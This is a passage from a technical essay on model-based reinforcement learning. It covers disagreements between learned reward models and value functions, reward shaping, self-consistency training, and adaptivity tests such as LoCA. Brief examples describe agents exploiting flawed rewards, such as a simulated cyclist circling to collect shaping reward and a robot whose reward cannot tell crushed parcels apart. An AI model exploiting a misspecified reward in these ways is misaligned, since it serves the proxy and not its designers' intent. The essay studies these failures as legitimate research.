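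The users in these experiments were programs that applied the true reward function, so they never misread an image or tired of answering. Real people would do worse, especially on the strange trajectories that are the reason for using the method. Random exploration can also lead the agent into unsafe states before anyone has labelled them, although designers could replace it with recordings of safe behaviour. The method can ask users about a danger only if the world model can simulate it.

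ReQueST in effect gives agents that learn from human judgement a slow and costly form of query access. But it corrects only the reward model. Its planner adds up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps and uses no value function. If an agent also plans with a value function $\hat v$, its reward model could agree with the human on every query and the agent could still choose a bad plan, because $\hat v$ overestimates the rewards after the last imagined step.

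## When the reward model and the value function disagree

The reward model and the value function can contradict each other. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes gives a reason for keeping both. Suppose that in a rollout with $\gamma = 1$ the value function gives one state a value of 5 and the next state a value of 1. The agent may expect a reward of 4 on that step, with the remaining rewards worth only 1. Or it may expect no reward on that step, in which case the value function is wrong about at least one of the two states. The planner needs a reward model to distinguish these cases, because the values are the same in both.

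### Measuring the contradiction

The inconsistency of a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$\delta = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat v(s') - \hat v(s).$$

If the reward model predicts 4 in Byrnes's example, $\delta = 4 + 1 - 5 = 0$, and the reward explains the drop in value from 5 to 1. If it predicts 0, $\delta = -4$, which shows that the estimates are inconsistent but not which one is wrong. The value function may overrate the first state or underrate the second, the reward model may have missed a reward, or the world model may have predicted the wrong next state.

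A single step can also have a nonzero $\delta$ when every estimate is correct. If a coin toss leads to a state worth 9 or a state worth 1, the value before the toss is 5, and in a rollout that reaches the worse state, the value drops by 4 with no reward. $\delta$ also depends on the action, because $\hat v(s)$ assumes that the agent follows its policy. In the warehouse, the junction is worth 8.1 to a robot that turns right. A rollout that turns left earns 2 and ends, so $\delta = 2 - 8.1 = -6.1$, which correctly measures how much worse the left turn is. The estimates contradict each other only if $\delta$ differs from zero on average over the policy's own actions and the states that may follow. Forcing $\delta$ to zero for every action would wrongly give all actions the same score.

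Adding up these terms along a rollout shows how planning depth comes in. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \hat r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^k \hat v(s_k)}_{\text{score at depth } k} \;-\; \hat v(s_0) \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\delta_i .$$

If every $\delta_i$ is zero, a plan has the same score at every depth. Otherwise, the score depends on where the planner stops. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) measure this dependence. They compute the value of one state at several depths, always with actions from the agent's policy, and define model-value inconsistency as the spread of the results. Depth zero uses the value function alone, and greater depths rely more on the model.

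### Which reward the values should match

Byrnes had once warned that an agent's value function might differ from its reward function. Abram Demski, another researcher on AI alignment, replied that it ought to differ. If the reward is for being high up, someone at the top of a playground slide is getting a high reward, but the value of that position is low, because they will soon be at the bottom. Byrnes accepted the point and changed his warning to refer to the sum of rewards. (The two also discussed whether such an agent would aim at the reward signal itself, which a later section takes up.)

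Under Demski's criterion, a value function matches a reward function if it solves the Bellman equation for that reward function and the agent's world model. A more ambitious criterion would replace the world model with the real world. No trained network will solve the equation exactly, and Demski later suggested a looser standard, under which the value function must predict well and almost never be catastrophically wrong. A low average error would not be enough to meet that standard, for the reasons given in the previous section.

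If the agent has query access, there is one reward function to put into the equation. If it has to learn the reward, there are two, and so two tests:

$$\hat v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat v(s')\right].$$

The agent can test its values against $\hat r$ in imagination as often as it likes, but testing them against $R$ requires rewards it has actually received. The warehouse robot's reward model predicts 2 at the door, where the true reward is 10. Values of 2 at the door, 1.8 in the corridor and 1.62 at the junction agree perfectly with $\hat r$ but are far too low. The correct values of 10, 9 and 8.1 contradict $\hat r$, with $\delta = 2 - 10 = -8$ at the door. If the robot judged accuracy by agreement with $\hat r$, it would keep the wrong values and discard the correct ones.

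The reward model can still be wrong if both tests pass. Subtracting the two equations gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(s,a) - R(s,a)] = 0$ in every state, so the reward model matches $R$ on average over the actions that the policy takes. It may be wrong by any amount about actions that the policy never takes, which a planner also considers. Neither equation contains $R^*$, so a robot that delivers crushed parcels can still pass both tests.

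### One contradiction and two repairs

In a small example with $\gamma = 1$, turning left leads to state A and turning right leads to state B, both with a reward of 0. From either state, one more step ends the episode. The reward model predicts 2 for the step from A and 5 for the step from B, while the value function assigns 4 to A and 1 to B. The inconsistency is $2 - 4 = -2$ at A and $5 - 1 = 4$ at B.

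A planner of depth one scores the two turns by $\hat v$ and goes left. A planner of depth two scores them by $\hat r$ and goes right. Training can remove the contradiction by changing either estimate:

| | Left (A) | Right (B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, no repair | 4 | 1 | left |
| Depth 2, no repair | 2 | 5 | right |
| $\hat v$ changed to fit $\hat r$, either depth | 2 | 5 | right |
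| $\hat r$ changed to fit $\hat v$, either depth | 4 | 1 | left |

Each repair brings $\delta$ to zero in both states and makes the planner's choice the same at every depth, yet the two repaired agents take opposite actions. If both estimates instead move halfway, A and B both end up at 3 and the planner is indifferent. If they move by different amounts, the choice depends on which moved further, and therefore on something as arbitrary as the two networks' learning rates.

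If a planner always searches to the same depth, its behaviour does not reveal the disagreement. At depth one it always goes left, even though its reward model predicts more reward on the right. The disagreement becomes visible when the depth changes, as it does during the training of TD-MPC. A MuZero-style tree search mixes depths within a single decision, because it averages the results of all simulations that passed through a state. The first visit to A returns 4 and every later visit returns 2, so after $n$ visits the average is $2 + 2/n$. For B it is $5 - 4/n$. If the search visits both equally often, left leads after one visit each, the two tie after two, and right leads from the third visit on, so more computation reverses the decision without any new information about the world.

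Only an outside reward can show which estimate was right. Byrnes makes the same point in general terms, noting that an agent can update its value function or reward model to match the other where they clash, but needs actual rewards to tie either to the world. Even then, the agent learns about one state at a time. Suppose it goes left and receives 4 for the step from A. The value function was right about A, so the agent corrects the reward model there. The estimates for B still clash, and a planner of depth two now ranks right above left by 5 to 4. If the step from B then gives a reward of 5, the reward model was right about B. In that case, changing either one to match the other at both states would have replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one.

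### Where the contradictions come from

Some contradictions arise in ordinary training because the two estimates learn from different targets. The reward model adjusts to a new reward immediately, but the values of earlier states take longer to change. Suppose the warehouse owners cut the reward at the door from 10 to 2. If the robot learns values from one-step targets with full-sized updates, its first delivery after the cut corrects both $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ at the door. The corridor keeps its old value of 9 until the second delivery, and the junction keeps its old value of 8.1 until the third. Between the first and second deliveries, $\delta$ in the corridor is $0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 9 = -7.2$, although nothing has gone wrong with the training.

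The targets can differ even within the value function. Filos and colleagues describe how this happens in Muesli, an agent with a learned model much like MuZero's. Training unrolls the model for several imagined steps and fits a value estimate at each. Each estimate's target uses a stretch of real experience that starts at the matching step, so estimates further along the rollout are trained on later experience.

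Values also go out of date when the policy changes. The reward for going through the door is the same whatever the robot usually does, but the value of the junction is 2 under a policy of turning left and 8.1 under a policy of turning right. When the policy improves, the reward model can stay as it is, but the value function has to be updated. In some agents it may never fully match the new behaviour. Boyalakuntla and colleagues point out that a planner can behave differently from the actor, the separate learned policy whose behaviour the value function is supposed to evaluate. Such a planner scores its plans as if the weaker actor will take over after the last imagined step, although the planner will actually plan again. This probably makes it undervalue states from which only careful planning leads to a good result.

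Contradictions are likely to be larger in unfamiliar states. Where data are plentiful, training pulls the model and the value function towards their true counterparts, which are consistent with each other. Elsewhere, each network extrapolates in its own way. Filos and colleagues show this in a one-dimensional toy problem by comparing value estimates at depths zero to ten. After training, the estimates coincide at states in the training data and spread out away from them.

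Even when the reward model and the value function are both accurate, errors in the world model can make them disagree. The planner evaluates $\hat v(s_0)$ on the agent's actual state, but later rewards and values on imagined states. For agents that plan with compressed internal states, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) splits the error of a predicted reward into the reward model's own one-step error and the error caused by drift in the imagined state. Over a whole plan, the reward model's own error grows in proportion to the plan's depth, while the error from drift can grow with the square of the depth.

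Suppose each step moves the imagined state a further 0.01 away from the true one, and the predicted reward shifts by the same amount as the state. This drift adds $0.01 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 9) = 0.45$ to the error of a ten-step plan and 12.25 to that of a fifty-step plan. A reward model with an error of 0.01 per step adds only 0.1 to the error of the ten-step plan and 0.5 to that of the fifty-step plan.

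Byrnes doubts that a capable agent could ever be free of such conflicts. Training adjusts the agent's estimates a little at a time by simple rules, and the agent has not traced every connection between the parts of its world model. It may therefore rate a course of action highly when represented one way and poorly when represented another. Byrnes thinks some of these conflicts may fade with time, but sees no guarantee.

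In all these cases, $\hat r$ is meant to predict reward. But human feedback may measure something other than reward, and if it does, more data of the same kind will not remove the disagreement.

### An advantage function in place of a reward

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it walks two steps towards the goal, and in another it walks two steps away. The agent's total reward is −2 in both clips, so people would have no preference if they judged clips by the rewards in them, but nearly everyone would prefer the first clip.

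Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain such choices by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return for taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is

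$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

An action's advantage is zero if it is the best action and negative otherwise. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4 because it wastes two steps and needs two more to get back.

If people choose by regret, the score that best fits their comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula is the optimal advantage function $A^*$, which the designers mistake for a reward model. Earlier work by Knox and others found that regret predicted a set of real human preferences better than summed reward did. Knox and colleagues do not claim that regret describes everyone's judgements, but they think people rarely ignore where a clip starts and ends.

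An exact advantage function works as a reward when used alone. The best available reward is 0 in every state, so the best possible return is also 0 everywhere, and the agent does best by taking the action with the highest immediate reward, which is also a best action under the true reward. Knox and colleagues found that, in 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm even learned faster from a learned advantage function than from the true reward.

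Errors in the learned function do more harm. Because comparisons leave a constant undetermined, the best score in a state may come out slightly above or below zero. An agent using these scores as rewards will circle forever if it can find a loop with a positive total, and will head for an exit if every loop has a negative total, whether or not it should. In 1,080 training runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that took the action with the highest score. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. A program generated all the comparisons from the regret formula, so the experiments show what follows if people judge by regret, but don't test whether they do.

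Knox and colleagues did not study a planner that combines the learned function with a separate value function, but their definitions imply what would happen. Under the reward $A^*$ the correct value of every state is 0. Suppose that the agent's value function has learned $V^*$ instead, from the true rewards. If each action has a certain outcome, the score of a one-step plan is

$$A^*(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') = r(s,a) + 2\gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

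The term $V^*(s)$ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action the planner chooses. But the planner counts the value of the next state twice, once in the advantage and once through the value function. At depth $k$, the intermediate values cancel, and the planner counts the value of the last imagined state twice.

A planner that scores each action by its advantage plus the discounted value of the next state puts off collecting its reward. Suppose the warehouse robot is at the door and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going through gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, while waiting gives no reward and leaves the robot where it is. Going through is the best action, so its advantage is 0, and no value follows it, so its score is also 0. Waiting has an advantage of $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ and a discounted next value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so its score is 8. The robot therefore waits, faces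 the same choice again, and never delivers the parcel.

Deeper planning fixes this particular case. A plan to wait for $k$ steps scores $10 \times (2 \times 0.9^k - 1)$, which stays above 0 up to a depth of six and falls below 0 at seven. A robot that looks three steps ahead, a common setting in continuous control, would still wait forever. The mix-up also shows in the inconsistency $\delta$. For the best action, $A^*$ is 0, so $\delta = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is the negative of the true reward that the designers thought they were modelling.

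Whether an agent risks double counting depends on how it learned its value function. A Dreamer agent trains its value function on the reward model's scores, so the values would tend towards 0 and nothing would be counted twice. The risk arises when an agent learns its reward model $\hat r$ from human comparisons but gets its value function $\hat v$ from another source, such as returns from the environment or an earlier agent trained on a different reward.

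### Shaping in only one of the estimates

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a task learns slowly, so designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Careless shaping changes which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

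Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who rides in a circle loses on the way out whatever they gain on the way back. More generally, the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. To prove this, one subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and regroups the terms, which gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with solution $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The potential is the same for all actions in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. The value of any policy also falls by $\Phi(s)$. The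 advantage function is the special case $\Phi = V^*$, so the optimal value of every state is zero under that shaping.

The guarantee covers an agent whose rewards and values both reflect the shaping. Suppose $\hat r$ includes the shaping term and $\hat v$ still estimates the original reward. The potentials along a rollout cancel except at its two ends, so the planner computes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^k \hat v(s_k) \;+\; \gamma^k\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0).$$

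All plans start in $s_0$, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses. The remaining error in each plan's estimated value is $\gamma^k\Phi(s_k)$, so the planner favours plans that end in a state of high potential. If $\hat v$ includes the shaping and $\hat r$ does not, the error has the opposite sign. This could happen if designers removed the progress rewards after training but kept the old value function.

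For example, suppose the left turn in the warehouse gives a reward of 10 instead of 2, making it better than the right turn, which is worth 8.1. To encourage deliveries, the designers give the corridor a potential of 5 and the door 10, and leave the junction and the end of the task at 0. The shaping is in the reward model but not in the value function.

| Planning depth | Left | Right | Error in the score for right |
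|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.6 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |

The planner wrongly turns right at depths one and two. The error is larger at depth two because the plan then stops at the door, where the potential is highest. At depth three the plan runs to the end of the task, the potentials cancel, and the planner turns left. In a long task no plan reaches the end, so the potentials don't cancel. With a discount factor near 1, discounting removes very little of the error from a short plan.

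Testing the reward model by itself would not reveal the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes that the main use of a learned reward function is to compute an optimal policy, and it identifies all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies the same. For that use, two reward models that differ only by a potential are equally good. A robot that fully optimized the shaped warehouse reward would turn left every time. The planner fails only when it combines the reward model with a value function learned for a different version of the reward.

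In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) studied planners that stop after a fixed number of steps. They showed that shaping the reward with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the score of the last state. Shaping can therefore replace a missing value function, but if the agent already scores the last state with a value function, shaping in effect adds a second one to that score.

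Sorg and colleagues also give a reason why a departure from the true reward is not always a fault. Planners that sample possible futures make errors throughout the search, and taking the maximum of several noisy estimates inflates scores at every level. A value estimate applied only to the last state can do little about this. In their experiments, agents whose reward function was altered to suit the planner could earn more true reward than agents with the best possible estimate at the last state. Such a reward function would look inconsistent with the true values, but correcting it would make the agent perform worse.

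The proof compares two plans that start in the same state and reach the same final state by different routes. At a given depth, the value function at the final state adds the same amount to both plans, while the reward function can favour one route. So if the reward model overrates one route, no change to the final state's value can correct the planner's choice between them.

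## Making the two estimates agree and reading their disagreement

When the reward model and the value function contradict each other, designers can train them to agree, or they can leave the contradiction in place and measure it, since a large one suggests that the agent is somewhere it knows little about. Both approaches rely on the Bellman equation, which the true rewards, dynamics and values satisfy together, although wrong estimates can satisfy it too.

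### Changing only the values

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, treats the agent's model as the best available description of the environment and changes only the value function. The agent picks a state, uses the model to simulate a step from it, and moves $\hat v(s)$ towards $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \hat v(s')$. The update takes computation but no new experience.

Dyna would have helped the warehouse robot when the owners cut the reward at the door from 10 to 2, because the first delivery left outdated values of 9 in the corridor and 8.1 at the junction. With Dyna, the robot imagines walking down the corridor, which lowers the corridor's value to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and then imagines turning right, which lowers the junction's value to 1.62. A planner of depth one then turns left on the next trip. Without Dyna, it would have turned right again, because $0.9 \times 9$ is more than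 the 2 for turning left.

If $\hat r$ is wrong at the door, the same imagined steps spread the error back to the corridor and the junction.

### Changing the model as well

In Dyna, information passes from the model to the values and never back. Farquhar and colleagues conjectured that agents would learn faster if it could pass both ways, and that agreement might be a sensible default where data are scarce. They proposed three losses, each summed over an imagined rollout that follows the agent's policy. Let $y_k$ be the target that Dyna would use at step $k$: the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next imagined state. The losses are then

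$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{residual}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k}\big(y_k - \hat v(s_k)\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k}\big(\mathrm{sg}[y_k] - \hat v(s_k)\big)^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k}\big(y_k - \mathrm{sg}[\hat v(s_k)]\big)^2$$

$\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the bracketed expression as a constant and does not adjust the parameters that produce it. All three losses equal the sum of the squared inconsistencies $\delta^2$ and differ only in which parameters training may change to reduce it.

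| Rule | Reward model | World model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | fixed | fixed | changes |
| Direct | fixed | changes | changes |
| Reverse | changes | changes | changes only through the next state's value |
| Residual | changes | changes | changes |

Dyna also minimizes the direct loss, but adjusts only the value function's parameters. The direct rule adjusts the world model's parameters as well, because every imagined state after the first is that model's output. In a rollout that starts at the junction, the corridor is an imagined state with a value of 9 and a target of 1.8. Training can reduce this difference by lowering the value of corridors, or by changing the world model so that turning right leads to a less valuable state. The direct rule never changes $\hat r$. Farquhar and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, since reward models usually learn well from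 observed rewards.

The reverse rule would make the estimates worse in this example, because it treats the outdated corridor value of 9 as correct and changes other estimates to fit it. If it changes only the reward model, the predicted reward for walking down the corridor rises from 0 to 7.2. If it changes only the door's value, that value rises from 2 back to 10, which undoes the correction from the delivery. The residual rule moves every estimate part of the way, including those that were already right.

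### Agreement without truth

The easiest way to satisfy the Bellman equation is to predict zero reward and zero value everywhere. Every $\delta$ is then zero, but so is the score of every plan, so the planner cannot rank them. Farquhar and colleagues identify this degenerate solution as a risk of the residual rule, which can reach it by shrinking all the estimates together.

There are many others. If actions have certain outcomes, setting $\hat r(s,a) = \hat v(s) - \gamma \hat v(s')$ makes any value function consistent, however absurd. Every action in a state then scores exactly $\hat v(s)$, so this planner is indifferent as well. The residual and reverse losses push the estimates in that direction, because they square $\delta$ separately for each action and can be lowered by adjusting $\hat r$ until all actions score the same. The direct loss has less of this problem. For a given set of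 targets, the best $\hat v(s)$ is their average over the policy's actions, and fitting it does not change the differences between actions.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that "self-consistency is *not* all you need". They therefore always combine a self-consistency loss with a grounded one, which fits the reward model, the world model and the values to real experience:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{grounded}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-consistency}}$$

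The grounded term rules out the all-zero solution wherever the agent has received rewards. It constrains the two estimates much less in imagined states unlike any in the data, which is where they are most likely to conflict.

### How the rules performed

The first tests used small random decision problems with 20 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.99 and rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution. Farquhar and colleagues repeated each experiment 30 times. They tried two kinds of world model, one that learned to predict the next state and one that, like MuZero's, learned to predict only the next state's value.

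When the task was to estimate the values of a random policy, Dyna learned faster than a baseline without a model, and the direct rule learned faster still with both kinds of model. The residual rule was ineffective and the reverse rule was harmful. The grounded value update in these problems does not use the model, so the harm must have come from the reverse rule's changes to the values, presumably to $\hat v(s')$, which it pushes towards what the previous state's value implies. When the agent also had to choose good actions, the rules differed less. The direct rule again finished best, and the residual and reverse rules were competitive.

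The larger experiments added the rules to a version of Muesli and ran it on five Atari games and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get them stuck. Each result came from five runs. Dyna consistently made the agent worse, although earlier work had succeeded on Atari with Dyna-style training, using world models that learned to predict observations. The residual rule did badly, by a wider margin than in the small problems. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that it drifted towards degenerate solutions. The direct rule improved learning in all but one of the environments. The reverse rule helped in several, but less reliably.

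They then tested the direct rule on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, adding some random noise to the imagined starting states and actions. The median score improved modestly over the baseline. On a 9×9 Go board, agents that learned through self-play with the direct rule did better against the program Pachi than agents that learned without it, whether or not they used tree search at test time.

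These gains do not show that the direct rule made the agents' values more accurate. A variant that used the loss to change the model but not the values did about as well as the full rule. The loss also helped an agent that never used its model to choose actions or estimate values, so part of the benefit probably comes from better internal representations. Performance was considerably worse when the rollouts replayed only the actions the agent had really taken, so the variety of imagined actions mattered too. Performance also fell when rollouts were longer than the five steps used in grounded training.

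Farquhar and colleagues started the agent on the small problems with increasingly noisy reward models and measured how well it learned its values. The direct rule lost effectiveness faster than Dyna did. Under both rules, only real data corrects $\hat r$, and a bad reward model spoils the values. Under the direct rule, it also spoils the world model, which spoils the values further. An agent that learns its reward from a limited supply of human judgements would have this problem for longer than one that collects rewards at every step.

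### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

Filos and colleagues used the disagreement between the estimates as information instead of removing it. They call the $k+1$ estimates of a state's value, at depths 0 to $k$, an implicit value ensemble. The spread of these estimates works like the disagreement between separately trained networks, without the need to train several. The agent can add a multiple of the spread to a plan's score to seek out states it knows little about, or subtract it to stay in familiar ones.

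The experimenters first used an empty 5×5 grid in which every reward was zero. The agent learned from 500 random steps, with all steps into or out of the top left cell removed. The estimates then disagreed most about that cell and its surroundings, and deeper ensembles spread the disagreement further across the grid. An agent that sought disagreement was more likely to reach the top left cell than one that moved at random, and did about as well as one that used an ensemble of separate value functions. When the experimenters made moves far more random than in training, an agent that avoided disagreement still tended to stay away from the cell.

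For a harder test, they trained Muesli on five games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically. The spread was low on training levels and higher on levels the agent had never seen. Training on more levels lowered the spread on unseen ones, and scores there rose.

The clearest effect on behaviour came from Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 1,000 points per episode for walking. Filos and colleagues made exploration harder by setting every reward below a threshold to zero, so that clumsy early attempts earned nothing. They compared plain Dreamer with versions that plan at each step, and reported the average of three runs:

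| Agent | No threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Dreamer | 1000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Dreamer with a planner | 1000 | 540 | 240 | 40 |
| Planner using the mean over depths | 1000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Planner using the mean plus the spread | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 330 |
| Same, with separate value functions | 1000 | 1000 | 980 | 280 |

Adding a planner without the ensemble made Dreamer worse on every version with a threshold. Averaging over depths more than made up for this loss, and the bonus for disagreement brought the score to the maximum at a threshold of 0.3. At 0.5, the two kinds of ensemble score too closely to rank, given standard errors of 70 and 50 points.

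Averaging over depths is useful in itself. Filos and colleagues compared value targets from a single depth with the average of several in small versions of five Atari games. In Breakout, the average gave a score of 22.0, compared with 13.8 for depth one and 4.2 for depth five. In Freeway, it was no better than depth one. Averaging reduces errors that differ between depths, so it offers little protection against a mistake in $\hat r$ that $\hat v$ has already learned.

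### Errors that both estimates share

If the model and the value function are both accurate, they agree, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Filos and colleagues rely on this reasoning. The two can also agree when both are wrong, so agreement does not show that either is accurate.

When the robot parks in front of the glare, its reward model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value function trained on these predictions learns a value of $10/(1-0.9) = 100$ for staying there. At depth three, the reward model contributes 27.1 and the discounted value function contributes 72.9, for a total of 100. The true value is zero, but every other depth also gives 100, so the spread between the estimates is zero.

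This is a likely outcome in a Dreamer agent, which trains its value function only on rollouts from its own model, so any reward error that those rollouts visit often enough also ends up in the values. MuZero and Muesli use observed rewards in their value targets, so an isolated mistake in $\hat r$ is more likely to show up as disagreement. But their two estimates still learn from the same record and share many network parameters. Comparing the estimates also cannot reveal where $R$ differs from $R^*$, as it does for crushed parcels.

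Estimates can also agree simply because of their starting values. In the empty grid, the correct value of every cell was zero, and the agent's tables started with random numbers that only data could correct. The estimates for the missing cell disagreed because they still held those random numbers. If the reward and value tables had started at zero, the spread would have been zero everywhere, even though the agent would have known no more about the missing cell. In the Muesli experiments, Filos and colleagues added fixed random functions to the reward and value predictions to make them differ more on unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement therefore depends partly on design choices, and another agent with the same gaps in its knowledge might not show it.

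Training the estimates to agree makes their disagreement a less reliable measure of what the agent doesn't know. A self-consistency loss lowers the spread in imagined states without adding any knowledge of the real ones, so a designer who uses the direct rule and then measures ignorance by the spread may underestimate it. Filos and colleagues avoid this by sending the agent to collect data where its estimates disagree, so the agent reduces the disagreement by learning from that data.

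### Changing one reward and testing the rest

Experimenters can also check an agent from outside by changing a reward in one place and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes everywhere else. Neuroscientists use similar tests to tell whether an animal is planning or following habits. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted these tests for artificial agents under the name Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

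The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2, so the best policy from nearly everywhere is to go to T1. Once the agent has learned this, the experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1. They then let the agent train in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward many times but nothing of the rest of the environment. Finally, they place it midway between the two points and let it train everywhere. An agent that plans well with an up-to-date model should head for T2 at once.

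If $f_i$ is the fraction of trial runs that reach T2 in time at the $i$-th test, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, then

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

An ideal agent has zero regret. In a 25-by-4 grid, an agent that learned a model and recomputed all its values at every step also had zero regret, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the usual speed. An agent with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current state had a regret of about 1,700 steps. Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns without a model, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

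How many steps ahead the model predicts also matters. Van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict one, two or five steps ahead in a single jump, and found regrets of about 1,700, 24,900 and 34,800, respectively. A five-step prediction depends on what the agent does after its first action, so if the model was trained while the agent was heading for T1, its predicted rewards and states reflect that behavior. An ordinary one-step reward model avoids this because its predictions don't depend on later actions.

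They then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In its best setting, MuZero had a regret of about 2,200 steps, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which learns without a model. MuZero's regret was still well above zero on a very simple task, and doubling the number of search simulations made little difference. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that plans with a learned reward model and no value function, received no score because it could not solve the task.

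In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test pass or fail, arguing that the amount of extra training an agent needs depends on many things besides its model. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return from starting points all over the environment while its training is still confined to the zone around T1.

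In a grid world, three model-based methods learned the first task about equally well, but only one passed the test. That method used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states, much as Dyna does. Another method updated only the current state and failed because it never left the zone during the second phase. The third failed because its two-step model depended on the old policy. Both did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to T1 and collecting the reward of 1. The two failed methods mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, probably because they headed for the zone based on old values, then turned away at its edge based on new ones.

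Wan and colleagues suspect that part of MuZero's trouble is of the same kind, because it updates values only for states it has actually visited. Updating values for imagined states, as the direct rule does, might help, but Farquhar and colleagues did not test this.

### Old rewards in the training data

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the 2020 version of Dreamer, on a jointed arm with two targets that the agents saw only through images. Both failed, and maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards showed why. Like most such agents, DreamerV2 trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. With a large buffer, it kept training on a mix of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1, so its reward model overrated T1. If the experimenters emptied the buffer when the rewards changed, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the network forgot the rewards everywhere else, a problem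 called catastrophic forgetting.

Wan and colleagues avoided this dilemma with a simpler learner, a modified linear version of Dyna in which learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others. It adapted almost perfectly on Mountain Car. A version with neural networks did not adapt as well, whatever the size of its buffer.

A year later, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) remedied this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* by changing which experience the agent discards. Their buffer drops the oldest entry near the new one once that neighbourhood holds enough entries, rather than dropping the oldest entry overall when the buffer is full. To measure nearness, a network learns early in training to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. New experience around T1 then replaces old experience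 around T1 and leaves the data about T2 in the buffer.

With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all came close to the best possible return after the change. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 settled at the correct value of about 1. With a large ordinary buffer, it was about 2.5, which is what a model trained on squared error would predict if half its examples were out of date. Since this is higher than the reward of 2 at T2, even a perfect planner would have gone to the wrong target. With a small ordinary buffer, the model predicted the reward at T1 correctly but no longer predicted the reward at T2. The new buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 entries on Mountain Car compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

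A measure of disagreement could easily miss the error in the stale prediction of 2.5. DreamerV2 learns its values from the rewards its model predicts, so the values would come to agree with 2.5 as readily as with 1. The LoCA test exposes the error because the experimenters know the true reward and compare the agent's behavior with it.

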